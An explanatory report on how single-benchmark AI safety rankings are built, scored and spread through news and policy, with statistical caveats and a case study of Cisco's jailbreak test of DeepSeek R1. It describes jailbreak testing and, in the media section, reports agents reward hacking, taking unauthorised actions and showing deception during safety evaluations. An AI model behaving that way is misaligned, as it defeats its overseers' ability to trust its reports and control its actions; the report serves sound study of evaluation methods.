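# How single-benchmark AI safety rankings spread through the media, and what follows

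## How a test result becomes a safety ranking and then a headline

An AI safety benchmark tests whether a model will do something harmful or dishonest, such as explaining how to make a weapon, or cheating on a task and reporting success. It consists of a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring the model's answers or actions. Companies, universities and governments publish the results, often ranking named models from best to worst, and the press reports them. By the time a buyer or legislator sees a score, several people may have shortened the explanation of how it was produced.

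An invented example shows the parts. A security firm writes 50 requests for harmful material and puts each one to six chatbots. The 50 requests are the prompt set. Some are jailbreaks, meaning inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards should refuse. A separate AI model, working from written instructions, reads the 300 answers and marks each one safe or unsafe. That model and its instructions together form the scorer. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the scorer counts as successful. Model F complies with all 50 requests, so its rate is 100 percent; the other five models get 64, 48, 30, 12 and 6 percent. Putting the six in order gives a safety ranking, and a news site reports it under the headline "Model F is the least safe AI". (A real model, DeepSeek R1, received a 100 percent failure score in 2025.)

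The firm's result is narrower than the headline. The version of Model F on sale that week did worst of six models on 50 requests that the firm chose, according to one scorer. The firm learned nothing about the models it left out, and little about how Model F responds to everyday requests from ordinary people.

The arithmetic itself is simple. *ACTR* (2026), a paper on the safety of models across languages, gives the usual definition:

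ASR = (1/|D|) × Σ I(Q)

Here D is the prompt set, |D| is the number of prompts in it, and I(Q) is 1 if the response to prompt Q fulfils the malicious intent and 0 if the model refuses. The formula allows only these two values, so the scorer has to count a vague or half-useful answer as one or the other. In *ACTR*, the scorer is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which judges whether the response meaningfully complies with the request and does not just search for stock refusal phrases.

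### Who publishes the scores

Evaluators, the bodies that test models and publish results, have different reasons for doing this work. The security startup Gray Swan opened its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks and holds reports on 78 models. Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* advertises attack testing and protective software to enterprises and to the laboratories that build the most advanced models, so the tracker's tables include potential customers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, ranks four models by what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. At Stanford University, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues ran 24 models through five benchmarks for *HELM Safety* (2024). Some governments also have testing bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and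 Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

Developers also test their own models and publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a release. Most public safety data come from developers' own evaluations, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a story from the US outlet TechCrunch.

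Some evaluators don't name the models they test. The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* recounts that in 2024 the industry group MLCommons scored 14 chatbots and rated five of them "High Risk", but withheld their names and warned readers not to take the results as real safety signals. Kaiyom and colleagues complained that the UK institute had likewise reported on five language models without naming them. Outsiders could not check such results or turn them into a ranking of products. The trackers of 2026 do publish names, which reporters need for a story about the worst model.

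### How a safety score differs from a capability score

Most readers know AI scores from capability tests, which work like school exams. The Markup explains that many are scored as a percentage out of 100. Google's chief executive, for example, announced that a Gemini model had scored 90.0 percent on Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a test of about 15,000 multiple-choice questions, each with a predetermined correct answer.

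Safety tests have no such answer key. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) point out in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* that there is often no objective label for whether a response is "unsafe". The scorer has to infer it from signs, such as whether the model complied with the request or gave details that someone could act on. Evaluators also use different thresholds. Of the five benchmarks in that study, JailbreakBench counts a response as unsafe only if it contains specific harmful details, while ForbiddenQuestions counts a response that provides some level of answer. The underlying problem is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The linguist Emily Bender told The Markup that capability benchmarks lack it. The same objection applies to safety benchmarks, which often lack objective labels as well.

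A model can also get a perfect safety score on a simple refusal test by refusing every request, even though that would make it useless. *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The index addresses this problem by combining the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones, giving the refusal rate more weight.

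A safety score also depends on what the evaluator tested. A chatbot on sale is usually a model plus filters that screen its inputs and outputs. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a benchmark covering four languages, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both had perfect scores, entirely because moderation in the developers' interface blocked every attack prompt before it reached the model. Customers who buy the same service get that protection, but the scores don't show how either model would respond to a prompt that got past the filter. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, and models with downloadable weights on local machines without safety filters. This is reasonable, since a motivated attacker would encounter the models in those forms. But a reader who sees only a single ranked list will assume that all the models were tested under the same conditions.

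Finally, a high number may be good or bad. One hundred percent is the best possible mark on a capability test and the worst possible attack success rate. Evaluators have not settled on a direction:

| Source | What the number is | A high number means |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, reward hacking | Share of runs in which the model cheated | Less safe |
| Khan and Hadfield-Menell | Share of responses scored unsafe; rank 1 is the least safe model | Less safe |
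| *AIR-BENCH Live* | Average from 0 (full compliance) to 1 (refusal) | Safer |
| Artificial Analysis | Refusals of harmful requests combined with answers to harmless ones | Safer |
| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | Attacker's cost of a reliable jailbreak | Safer |

"Reward hacking" in the first row means getting a high score or appearing to succeed by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task. If a journalist writes that a model "scored 8 percent on safety", readers can't interpret the number unless they know whether a higher score is better or worse. "Ranked first" is just as ambiguous.

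### The stages of the route

In the invented example, the number passes through six stages: the test, its publication, a news story, social media posts, a citation by a buyer or an official, and a response from the developer. Real cases are less orderly. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) map developers, evaluators, consumers, regulators, funders and the media, with arrows running in several directions. A company choosing a chatbot may read a leaderboard directly, hear about it from the news, or both. The map is the framework for a computer simulation, so it shows where influence could flow but doesn't measure how much influence there is.

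At the testing stage, information is lost when the tester doesn't record the exact model version, the date, the settings, the filters in place or the number of attempts. The number of attempts matters because a low success rate per attempt can become a high one over many attempts. Gray Swan's figure for chemical-weapons requests is the chance that an attack succeeds within one attempt, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7 percent. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 20 of them would succeed with probability 1 − 0.943²⁰, or about 69 percent. Real attempts are not independent, because a safeguard that stops one wording will often stop similar ones and because attackers learn from failure.

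Publication reduces the test record to a page and a chart. The front page of Gray Swan's tracker keeps much of the detail. Under "Reward Hacking", it states that the figure is the share of runs in which the agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models, and that lower is better. But the average hides how much a model's cheating varies between scenarios. A model that always cheats in five scenarios and never in the other 20 gets 20 percent, the same as one that cheats in a fifth of its runs in every scenario. The company also offers press kits with a summary, charts, data, logos and a citation line, and anyone may reuse the charts. A reporter on a deadline can therefore publish an accurate chart without opening the methods page.

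News stories lose most of a test's conditions in the headline. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported on work by the AI Security Institute. The headline is true, but the institute had tested five models, on cybersecurity tasks, and readers don't learn either fact until the summary line. A story can also lose the setting of the test. Some evaluations use a scenario that researchers stage to see whether a model will misbehave, and the rate of misbehaviour in it is not an estimate of the rate in daily use. In the summer of 2026, the same institute found that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions during tests. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, kept the laboratory in the headline. Scientific American's page headline described the agents as going "rogue" again,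 and only the line beneath it mentioned a safety evaluation. The title that the magazine supplied for link previews, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker), did include the tests, so the headline readers saw depended on where they found the story.

Editors also choose which models to mention. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) picks out the good results of OpenAI and Anthropic from Gray Swan's tracker, while *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) leads with the poor results of open models. Neither choice is wrong. The headline over Cawley's article also describes the models as "carrying out complex tasks", while Gray Swan calls them "ordinary tasks", a small change that alters what the cheating suggests.

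On social media, people may see only the headline. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020, and found that people had shared about 75 percent of forwarded links without clicking on them first. The links were to news and public affairs in general. AI stories may differ, but there is no obvious reason to expect people to click on them more often before sharing. Tone probably matters as well. If the finding in the title of *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* holds here, a post about Model F will reach more people than a post about the model that resisted 47 requests out of 50. Amplification is the growth in a claim's audience as outlets, accounts and institutions repeat it. Ten articles about one test can look like ten pieces of evidence, even though nobody has repeated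 the test.

Buyers and officials usually cite the score weeks or months later. By then the developer may have replaced the version the firm tested, and the citation may point to a news article, which leaves out the scorer and the prompt set. Buyers and officials may also overlook the test's purpose. A city choosing software to summarise planning documents has little use for a ranking based on requests for nerve agents, unless it also assumes that the ranking reflects the developer's general care.

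The developer may retrain the model, put a filter in front of it, dispute the method or publish its own figures, while the old headline stays online with the old number. The perfect scores in *AIR-BENCH Live* show how much a filter can improve results without any change to the model. An outsider often cannot tell whether a better score next time reflects a broad improvement or a fix for the published prompts. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data.

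### Three grades of evidence for an effect

Suppose a city bars its staff from using Model F two months after the headline. The timing alone does not show that the test caused the ban. Three claims about how the two are related are possible, and each needs more evidence than the one before.

The weakest claim about the score's influence is that the firm published it before the city decided, so officials could have seen it. The dates are enough to establish this. A stronger claim is that the city cited the score, which requires finding it in a memo, a tender or the minutes of a meeting. The strongest claim is that the city would have decided differently without the score. Evidence for that might include an earlier draft that approved Model F, an official's account of what changed their mind, or a purchasing rule that excludes any model above a certain attack success rate. If the memo also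 lists objections to where the developer stores its data, and the national government has already issued a ban, the 100 percent score may have strengthened the memo's wording without changing the decision.

Public health researchers have studied the gap between citation and influence for years. *Does citation matter?* (Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues, 2018) examined 86 policy documents on childhood obesity from the Australian state of New South Wales. Just under half cited research on obesity, most commonly to support an argument or a choice of solution. The researchers could not always tell why a study was cited or whether it had influenced anyone. Often, a citation showed only that the research was accessible and relevant.

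*Knowledge in process?* (de Goede, Putters and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes three ways officials use research: instrumental use, where they act directly on a finding; conceptual use, where it shapes how they understand a problem; and symbolic use, where they cite it to justify a position they hold for other reasons. A document that cites Model F's score for symbolic reasons can read exactly like one whose author acted on it. The paper also describes an older scheme, a ladder of seven steps that begins with people receiving the results and ends with a successful policy prompted by the research. A report can be available without reaching even the first step, since it's possible that nobody has opened it.

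It is also possible to underestimate a ranking's effect. *Evaluating Overton and Altmetric as tools for tracking healthcare research use*, which examines two services that trace citations in policy documents, notes that policymakers do not always cite the research that informed them. A purchasing officer may have dropped Model F because of the headline and written only "security concerns" in the file. A missing citation is therefore weak evidence that a ranking had no effect, particularly when the reasons for a decision are confidential.

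The direction of the search also matters. *Looking both ways*, a review of methods in this field, distinguishes forward tracing, which starts from research and looks for its uses, from backward tracing, which starts from policy and looks for the research behind it. A forward search on Model F's score would find the places that quote it but miss cities that read about the score and bought the model without quoting it. A backward search from a set of purchasing decisions would find those cities, along with the price, the contract terms and the other reasons officials gave.

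## Measurement studies: what one safety benchmark can show

A city that turns down Model F because of its score relies on one prompt set and one scorer, and another firm would probably have picked different ones. Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much those choices matter, using five published benchmarks: HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions. All five draw their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI companies, so a reader might expect similar results.

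### Five prompt sets crossed with five scorers

The researchers split each benchmark into its prompt set and its scorer and ran all 25 combinations. They used 13 models with downloadable weights. Four were ordinary chat models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families. Three were "abliterated" versions, altered so that they rarely refuse. The other six were popular fine-tuned models, which had been trained further, often for a field such as finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers marked that same answer, so the models' behaviour could not explain why two scorers disagreed about a prompt set.

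The most extreme result came from ForbiddenQuestions, whose own scorer marked 97.4 percent of the answers to its prompts as unsafe. For the same prompts, the unsafe share was about 45 percent with StrongREJECT's scorer, 35 percent with HarmEval's, 29 percent with HEx-PHI's and 12 percent with JailbreakBench's. A journalist could report that these models fail almost every time, or that they behave safely nearly nine times in ten, and cite a published scorer for either claim. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer also gave near-maximum rates on the other prompt sets. The researchers left it out when they ranked the models because a scorer that marks nearly everything unsafe cannot distinguish between models.

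Khan and Hadfield-Menell then compared how much the unsafe rate varied with the scorer and with the prompts. They used the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically lie from their average. When they swapped scorers and kept the prompts fixed, the median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points. When they swapped prompt sets and kept the scorer fixed, it was 9.9 points. Scorers mattered more than prompts for eight of the 13 models. The p-value was 0.05, so a difference this large would appear about one time in 20 even if scorers and prompts mattered equally. The researchers call the comparison suggestive, which seems right for 13 models.

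Scorers with a strict, explicit threshold gave steadier results. JailbreakBench's scorer had an average standard deviation of 0.056 across prompt sets, against 0.142 for StrongREJECT's, which combines ratings of refusal, specificity and convincingness. HarmEval's prompts caused the most disagreement between scorers (0.197). HarmEval selected them with an older toxicity filter, which favours offensive wording over requests that have a clearly harmful answer.

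The choice of benchmark hardly affected the models at the two ends of the ranking. Gemma-2 was always among the three safest of the 13, and two of the abliterated models, which had been altered to stop them refusing requests, were always among the four least safe. The order in between was much less stable. WiroAI-Finance, a finance model, moved across nine positions depending on the combination, and Meditron3, a medical model, moved across six. Buyers rarely need a benchmark to rule out an abliterated model. They are more likely to be choosing between two models in the middle, where another benchmark could reverse the order.

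Agreement also depended on the type of harm. For each category, the researchers checked how similarly different benchmarks ranked the models on that harm. They compared this with how similarly a single benchmark ranked them on different harms. If the benchmarks measure the harm itself, the first correlation should be higher. (A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.)

| Harm category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
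|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Only four of the ten categories passed, all narrowly. On privacy, a model's position depended more on who wrote the benchmark than on what the benchmarks had in common. The prompts behind the disagreements tended to be borderline, such as a question about how data breaches can expose private information. Some scorers penalise any substantial explanation, while others mark an answer unsafe only if it gives step-by-step instructions. The researchers matched categories by their labels, so two "privacy" sets may contain quite different requests. They treat this part of the study as exploratory.

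The main limitation is the choice of models. The four chat models have seven to nine billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models, and the study included no commercial product. It also treated each scorer as a single unit, so it can't show whether the judging model, its instructions or the threshold caused the differences.

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, found similar evidence in larger models by giving five models the same items as both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Changing the format shifted measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. On one bias benchmark, a model could score 90 percent with the answer options and 99 percent without them. The two formats needed different scorers, so the gap reflects the whole testing procedure and doesn't mean that the models became safer. Gringras also checked how the results would differ if a keyword search,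 rather than an AI judge, had identified refusals. Four of five exploratory findings would have changed, and some would have reversed.

Gringras also estimated the reliability of a combined score from four benchmarks at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.879. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite this work as evidence that results barely generalise from one benchmark to another. The interval in the October 2026 version is too wide to support that claim, since it includes both zero and high reliability.

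*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks that shared a safety label, such as "refusal" or "bias", often ranked the models quite differently, and some of the correlations were negative. In a subset of benchmarks on reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. Desai and colleagues warn against concluding that the safety benchmarks are badly made. "Bias" may cover several separate tendencies, so two good bias benchmarks can rank models differently if they test different ones.

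### When two attack success rates can be compared

Newspapers and company blogs often compare attack success rates. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give two conditions that together make such comparisons legitimate. They treat a published rate as an estimate of something broader, just as survival in a clinical trial estimates survival among future patients. The first condition, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates estimate comparable quantities. Comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year rate would fail this condition. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately estimates its quantity.

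Tests of AI models often fail the first condition because of the way they count attempts. Suppose that an attack succeeds 10 percent of the time on each try. A firm that tries each harmful request once will report an attack success rate of about 10 percent. A second firm tries each request ten times and counts the request as a success if any of the ten works. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is

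1 − (1 − 0.10)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.349 ≈ 0.65

Two firms can test the same model with the same attack and correctly report success rates of 10 percent and about 65 percent. The lower figure is for a single attempt, while the higher one is for an attacker who keeps trying, which may be the more realistic threat. A headline comparing one model's 65 percent with another's 10 percent from these two tests would report a difference that doesn't exist.

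Readers can't convert one figure into the other from the average alone. The calculation above assumes that every request has the same 10 percent chance of working. If one request in ten always works and the others never do, the average is still 10 percent, and the best-of-ten rate is also 10 percent. If half the requests work 20 percent of the time and half never work, the average is again 10 percent, but the best-of-ten rate is about 45 percent. To make the conversion possible, a tester would have to publish the results for each request.

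Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Meta's Llama 2. The newer method had a success rate of 89 percent and the older one 31 percent. For the newer method, the testers had sampled 392 responses to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. For the older method, they had generated only one response. A request that works 1 percent of the time has about a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 tries. In a separate experiment without a jailbreak, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random. At least one answer counted as a success for 83 percent of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model had reached 88 percent, though with a slightly different scorer.

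The second condition can fail because of the prompts. That earlier study had used the same 160 requests as examples of what AI companies prohibit. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were harmless. A high success rate on such a list is therefore weak evidence about safety.

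Scorers cause a subtler problem. Let α be the true attack success rate, t the share of real successes that the scorer recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate that the tester should expect to report is

expected rate = t × α + f × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 50 percent and a scorer that is right 80 percent of the time on each. The measured rates could still be 46 percent for one and 60 percent for the other if the scorer made different kinds of mistakes on each. This happens, for instance, when its true positive rate (t) is 0.76 and its false positive rate (f) is 0.16 on the first system, and t is 0.90 and f is 0.30 on the second. Using the same scorer for every model therefore doesn't guarantee a fair ranking. The tester has to check the scorer's errors on each model, and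 few published studies do.

### Sampling error and repeated runs

Even with a perfect scorer, 50 prompts are a small sample. One standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which the American statistician Edwin B. Wilson published in 1927. If a share p of n attempts succeeded, the interval runs between the two values of

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), breaks down at the extremes. For Model F, which complied with all 50 requests, it gives an interval from 100 to 100 percent, as if 50 prompts had removed all doubt. The Wilson formula gives these intervals for the six invented models:

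| Successful attacks out of 50 | Attack success rate | 95 percent Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (Model F) | 100% | 93–100% |
| 32 | 64% | 50–76% |
| 24 | 48% | 35–61% |
| 15 | 30% | 19–44% |
| 6 | 12% | 6–24% |
| 3 | 6% | 2–16% |

Model F is clearly the worst on this kind of prompt. (DeepSeek R1's 100 percent score also came from 50 prompts, so it has the same interval.) There is much weaker evidence that the model with 6 percent is safer than the one with 12 percent, although a ranking would put one above the other. Since all six models faced the same prompts, a tester could compare them more sensitively by checking which prompts produced different results.

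The formula assumes that the prompts are independent draws from a larger pool of similar requests. Benchmark authors usually write or select their prompts, so the interval doesn't account for selection bias. The formula is also easy to misuse when a test repeats each scenario many times.

Take again the model that gets 20 percent because it always cheats in five of 25 scenarios and never in the rest. Suppose that the tester ran each scenario 40 times, or 1,000 runs in total. If someone enters n = 1,000 in the Wilson formula, the interval is 18 to 23 percent. But after the first run of a scenario, the other 39 added nothing, because the model did the same thing every time. The test really has 25 observations, and with n = 25 the interval is 9 to 39 percent. Most cases lie between these extremes. Survey statisticians use an approximate formula for the effective sample size:

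effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how alike the runs of one scenario are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 40 runs per scenario and ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 runs give about as much information as 49 independent ones.

Repeated runs are still useful if the question is only about those 25 scenarios. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of statistical work by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed set of items, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider population of similar items. Generalized accuracy has a wider interval, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. A headline that calls one model more dishonest than another makes a claim about generalized performance,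 and repeated runs can't make up for a small number of scenarios when testing that claim; only adding scenarios can.

### Audits of how researchers design benchmarks

Benchmark authors do not routinely report the problems above, which makes those problems matter more. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmark papers from leading conferences. Only 16.0 percent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4 percent offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its authors said it did. Most papers defined the quality they were testing, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness".

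The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), changes the last finding slightly. It states that around half of the benchmarks test abstract ideas without clearly defining them. A word can be contested even when a paper defines it clearly, so this criticism is stronger than the figure supports.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into an eight-part checklist. They recommend that authors define what they are measuring, keep unrelated skills out of the score, choose representative items, disclose the limits of reused data, check whether the items have leaked into training data, report uncertainty, analyse the errors and justify the benchmark's relevance. Authors who skip a step should explain why. A buyer could put the same questions to any company that sells or promotes a safety ranking. The review covers only conference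 papers and leaves out benchmarks that companies publish on their own, including many of the rankings that reach the press. Alignment benchmarks made up 8.1 percent of the sample.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (January 2026). They found that 79 percent relied mainly or entirely on a binary result such as pass or fail. Under such scoring, writing an insulting joke and explaining how to make a nerve agent may each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those included a principled reason for the levels used. The review also found that 81 percent of the 210 tested only for known types of risk, with triggers fixed in advance.

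Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate on a type of request by how often people make such requests. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of those involving hate or toxicity. In a large collection of real conversations, self-harm requests made up about 0.05 percent of queries and hateful or toxic ones about 0.14 percent. The method therefore gives roughly one unsafe answer per 90,000 queries for self-harm and one per 15,000 for hate or toxicity, a sixfold difference even though the refusal rates look almost equal. It assumes that real users phrase their requests much like those in the benchmark. It also doesn't account for severity, and a rare unsafe answer about self-harm could do far more damage than a common insult.

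The model that evaluators test also differs from the product that people use. Most evaluators send prompts through an API, the interface that lets software call a model directly, while most of the public uses a website or an app. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (August 2026), Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues compared the two for ChatGPT. They ran 401 multiple-choice prompts from two benchmarks three times through each route, with and without web search. Without search, the website was less accurate than the API by 2.8 points on a bias benchmark and 2.6 points on a general safety benchmark. With search, the website was more accurate on the safety benchmark, scoring 84.4 percent to the API's 80.6 percent.

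These differences are small, and the one on the bias benchmark could be due to chance. Variation between runs may matter more. In the worst condition, 21 percent of the prompts did not get the same answer all three times. Refusals were also inconsistent. Four prompts led to a refusal, and three of those did so in only one of three runs. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a safeguard is useless if a user can get past it by resubmitting the question. Six refusals are little evidence for such a strong claim, but the reasoning is the same as in the best-of-ten example. The researchers tested one product, without logging in, during a single week.

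Governments have begun to write guidance on some of these points. In January 2026 CAISI published a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models, and invited comments until March 31. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The practices are voluntary and mainly for technical staff, though the agency also asked procurement specialists and business decision-makers for their views. The draft recommends that evaluators publish confidence intervals or standard errors and qualify their claims, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. (Later documents use a new abbreviation for the centre, CAISSI, as in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).)

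The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that an international network of testing institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed its own guidance in July. The guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) leaves out both the interpretation of results and adversarial "red-team" testing, including automated tests of refusal. Attack success rates come from red-team testing, so officials will need another source to learn how to interpret them.

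### Safety scores that follow general capability

An earlier criticism was that some safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 12 capability tests into a single score for each model, then checked how closely safety rankings followed it. Among chat models of that period, the correlation was 0.82 for a test of ethical knowledge and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could improve on both just by training a larger model. The researchers used "safetywashing" to mean presenting such gains as progress on safety.

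The pattern did not hold for every benchmark. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −0.67 between capability and scores on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, so more capable models tended to do worse. On the bias benchmark BBQ, the correlation with capability was 0.77 for questions with enough information to answer and −0.37 for deliberately ambiguous ones.

The models in that study are now several generations old, but Desai and colleagues returned to the question in September 2026 with newer models and many more benchmarks. Rankings on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour still correlated more strongly with capability than with each other, and for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capability was strongly negative. The results were similar for models from before and after October 2024. On refusal tests, by contrast, models that refused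 more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a high place in a refusal ranking may partly reflect general caution. A reader who sees only a list of models labelled "safety" can't tell whether it favours the most capable, the least capable or the most cautious models.

### What a flawed test can still establish

Large gaps between models can survive all these sources of error, provided the tester treated every model alike. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment, no combination of prompts and scorer put Gemma-2 below the two most unsafe abliterated models. The formula for scorer error leads to a similar conclusion about Model F. Suppose Model F and the safest of the six models had the same true attack success rate of 50 percent. To report 100 percent for Model F and 6 percent for the other, the scorer would have to count every failed attack on Model F as a success and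 miss at least 88 percent of the successful attacks on the other model. Scorers do make lopsided mistakes, but anyone who read a few dozen answers would notice errors on that scale.

Equal treatment matters because even a large gap can come from a difference in method. The 58-point gap between the two Llama 2 jailbreaks came from comparing 392 tries with one. Filters can have a similar effect when one developer's service blocks the prompts and another model runs without protection.

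A test can also reveal a real fault without producing a trustworthy percentage. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red-teaming from their criticism when it serves as an "existence proof", meaning that it aims to find examples of bad behaviour rather than measure how common it is. If a tester publishes a chatbot's instructions for a crime, an expert can check whether they work, even if the prompt set was small or the scorer was unreliable on other answers. If they do work, the developer has a fault to fix, even if competing models have the same one.

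The ForbiddenQuestions scorer marked 97 percent of the answers as unsafe, which greatly exaggerated the problem. But JailbreakBench's much stricter scorer, which looks for specific harmful details, still flagged about 12 percent of the answers to the same prompts.

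## A documented case: DeepSeek R1's 100 percent failure score

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model in January 2025. The company published the model's weights, so anyone could download and run it, and claimed to have matched leading American models at a fraction of the cost. US technology shares fell sharply. On January 31, Cisco, a networking company that also sells security software for AI, reported that R1 had failed to block any of 50 harmful requests, a failure rate of 100 percent. Within a week, two members of Congress had announced a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. A think-tank analysis, several letters from Congress and a federal evaluation followed. Most of these documents name their sources, so readers can check whether Cisco's score prompted them.

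### What Cisco tested

Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm that Cisco had bought the year before, and researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran the test. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public benchmark of 400 harmful requests in seven categories ranging from chemical weapons to copyright violations. They then used an automated program to search for a jailbreak for each request. They set each model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, to 0 so that others could reproduce the results. Software looked for refusals, and people checked the jailbreaks. The assessment cost less than $50.

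| Model | Developer | Jailbreaks found, out of 50 | Attack success rate | 95 percent Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 48 | 96% | 87–99% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 43 | 86% | 74–93% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 32 | 64% | 50–76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 18 | 36% | 24–50% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 13 | 26% | 16–40% |

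Cisco published the percentages. The counts follow from the 50 prompts, and the intervals from the Wilson formula.

Cisco defined the attack success rate as the percentage of requests "for which jailbreaks were found". That suggests a rate for an attacker who keeps trying, but the post does not specify the number of tries or how useful an answer had to be to count as a success. Cisco wrote that R1 gave an "affirmative answer" every time, which could mean anything from a vague outline to working instructions. Readers commenting below the post asked for examples, the detailed procedure and the size of the R1 model Cisco had used, since DeepSeek also offers smaller versions. The methodology names o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, but the results refer to "o1", and several news stories copied the shorter name.

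### What 50 prompts can separate

The test does not show that R1 was easier to jailbreak than Llama. Their intervals mostly overlap, and comparing the two models directly is no more conclusive. R1 failed on all 50 requests and Llama on 48, so if both faced the same requests, they differed on exactly two. If the models were equally easy to jailbreak, either was equally likely to be the one that resisted each of those two requests. The same model would then resist both half the time, just as two coin tosses match half the time. Another random 50 requests could easily have put Llama last.

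The difference between R1 and GPT-4o is less clear than the table suggests. Their intervals just touch, but R1 did worse on all seven requests where the two models differed. If the models were equally vulnerable, all seven results would go the same way only one time in 64, so this is fairly good evidence that R1 was weaker. The gaps between R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (32 requests) and between R1 and o1-preview (37 requests) are far too large to be luck.

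Because the researchers drew their prompts at random, these intervals apply to the whole of HarmBench, but not to other requests or other ways of attacking. Stanford also runs HarmBench as part of its HELM Safety suite, with its own procedure and a scale on which 1 is safest. The Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists R1 at 0.47 on HarmBench, ahead of Grok 4, a newer American model from xAI, at 0.40. R1 looked middling on Stanford's list, with an average of 0.87 over all five HELM tests, not far behind the 0.91 of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

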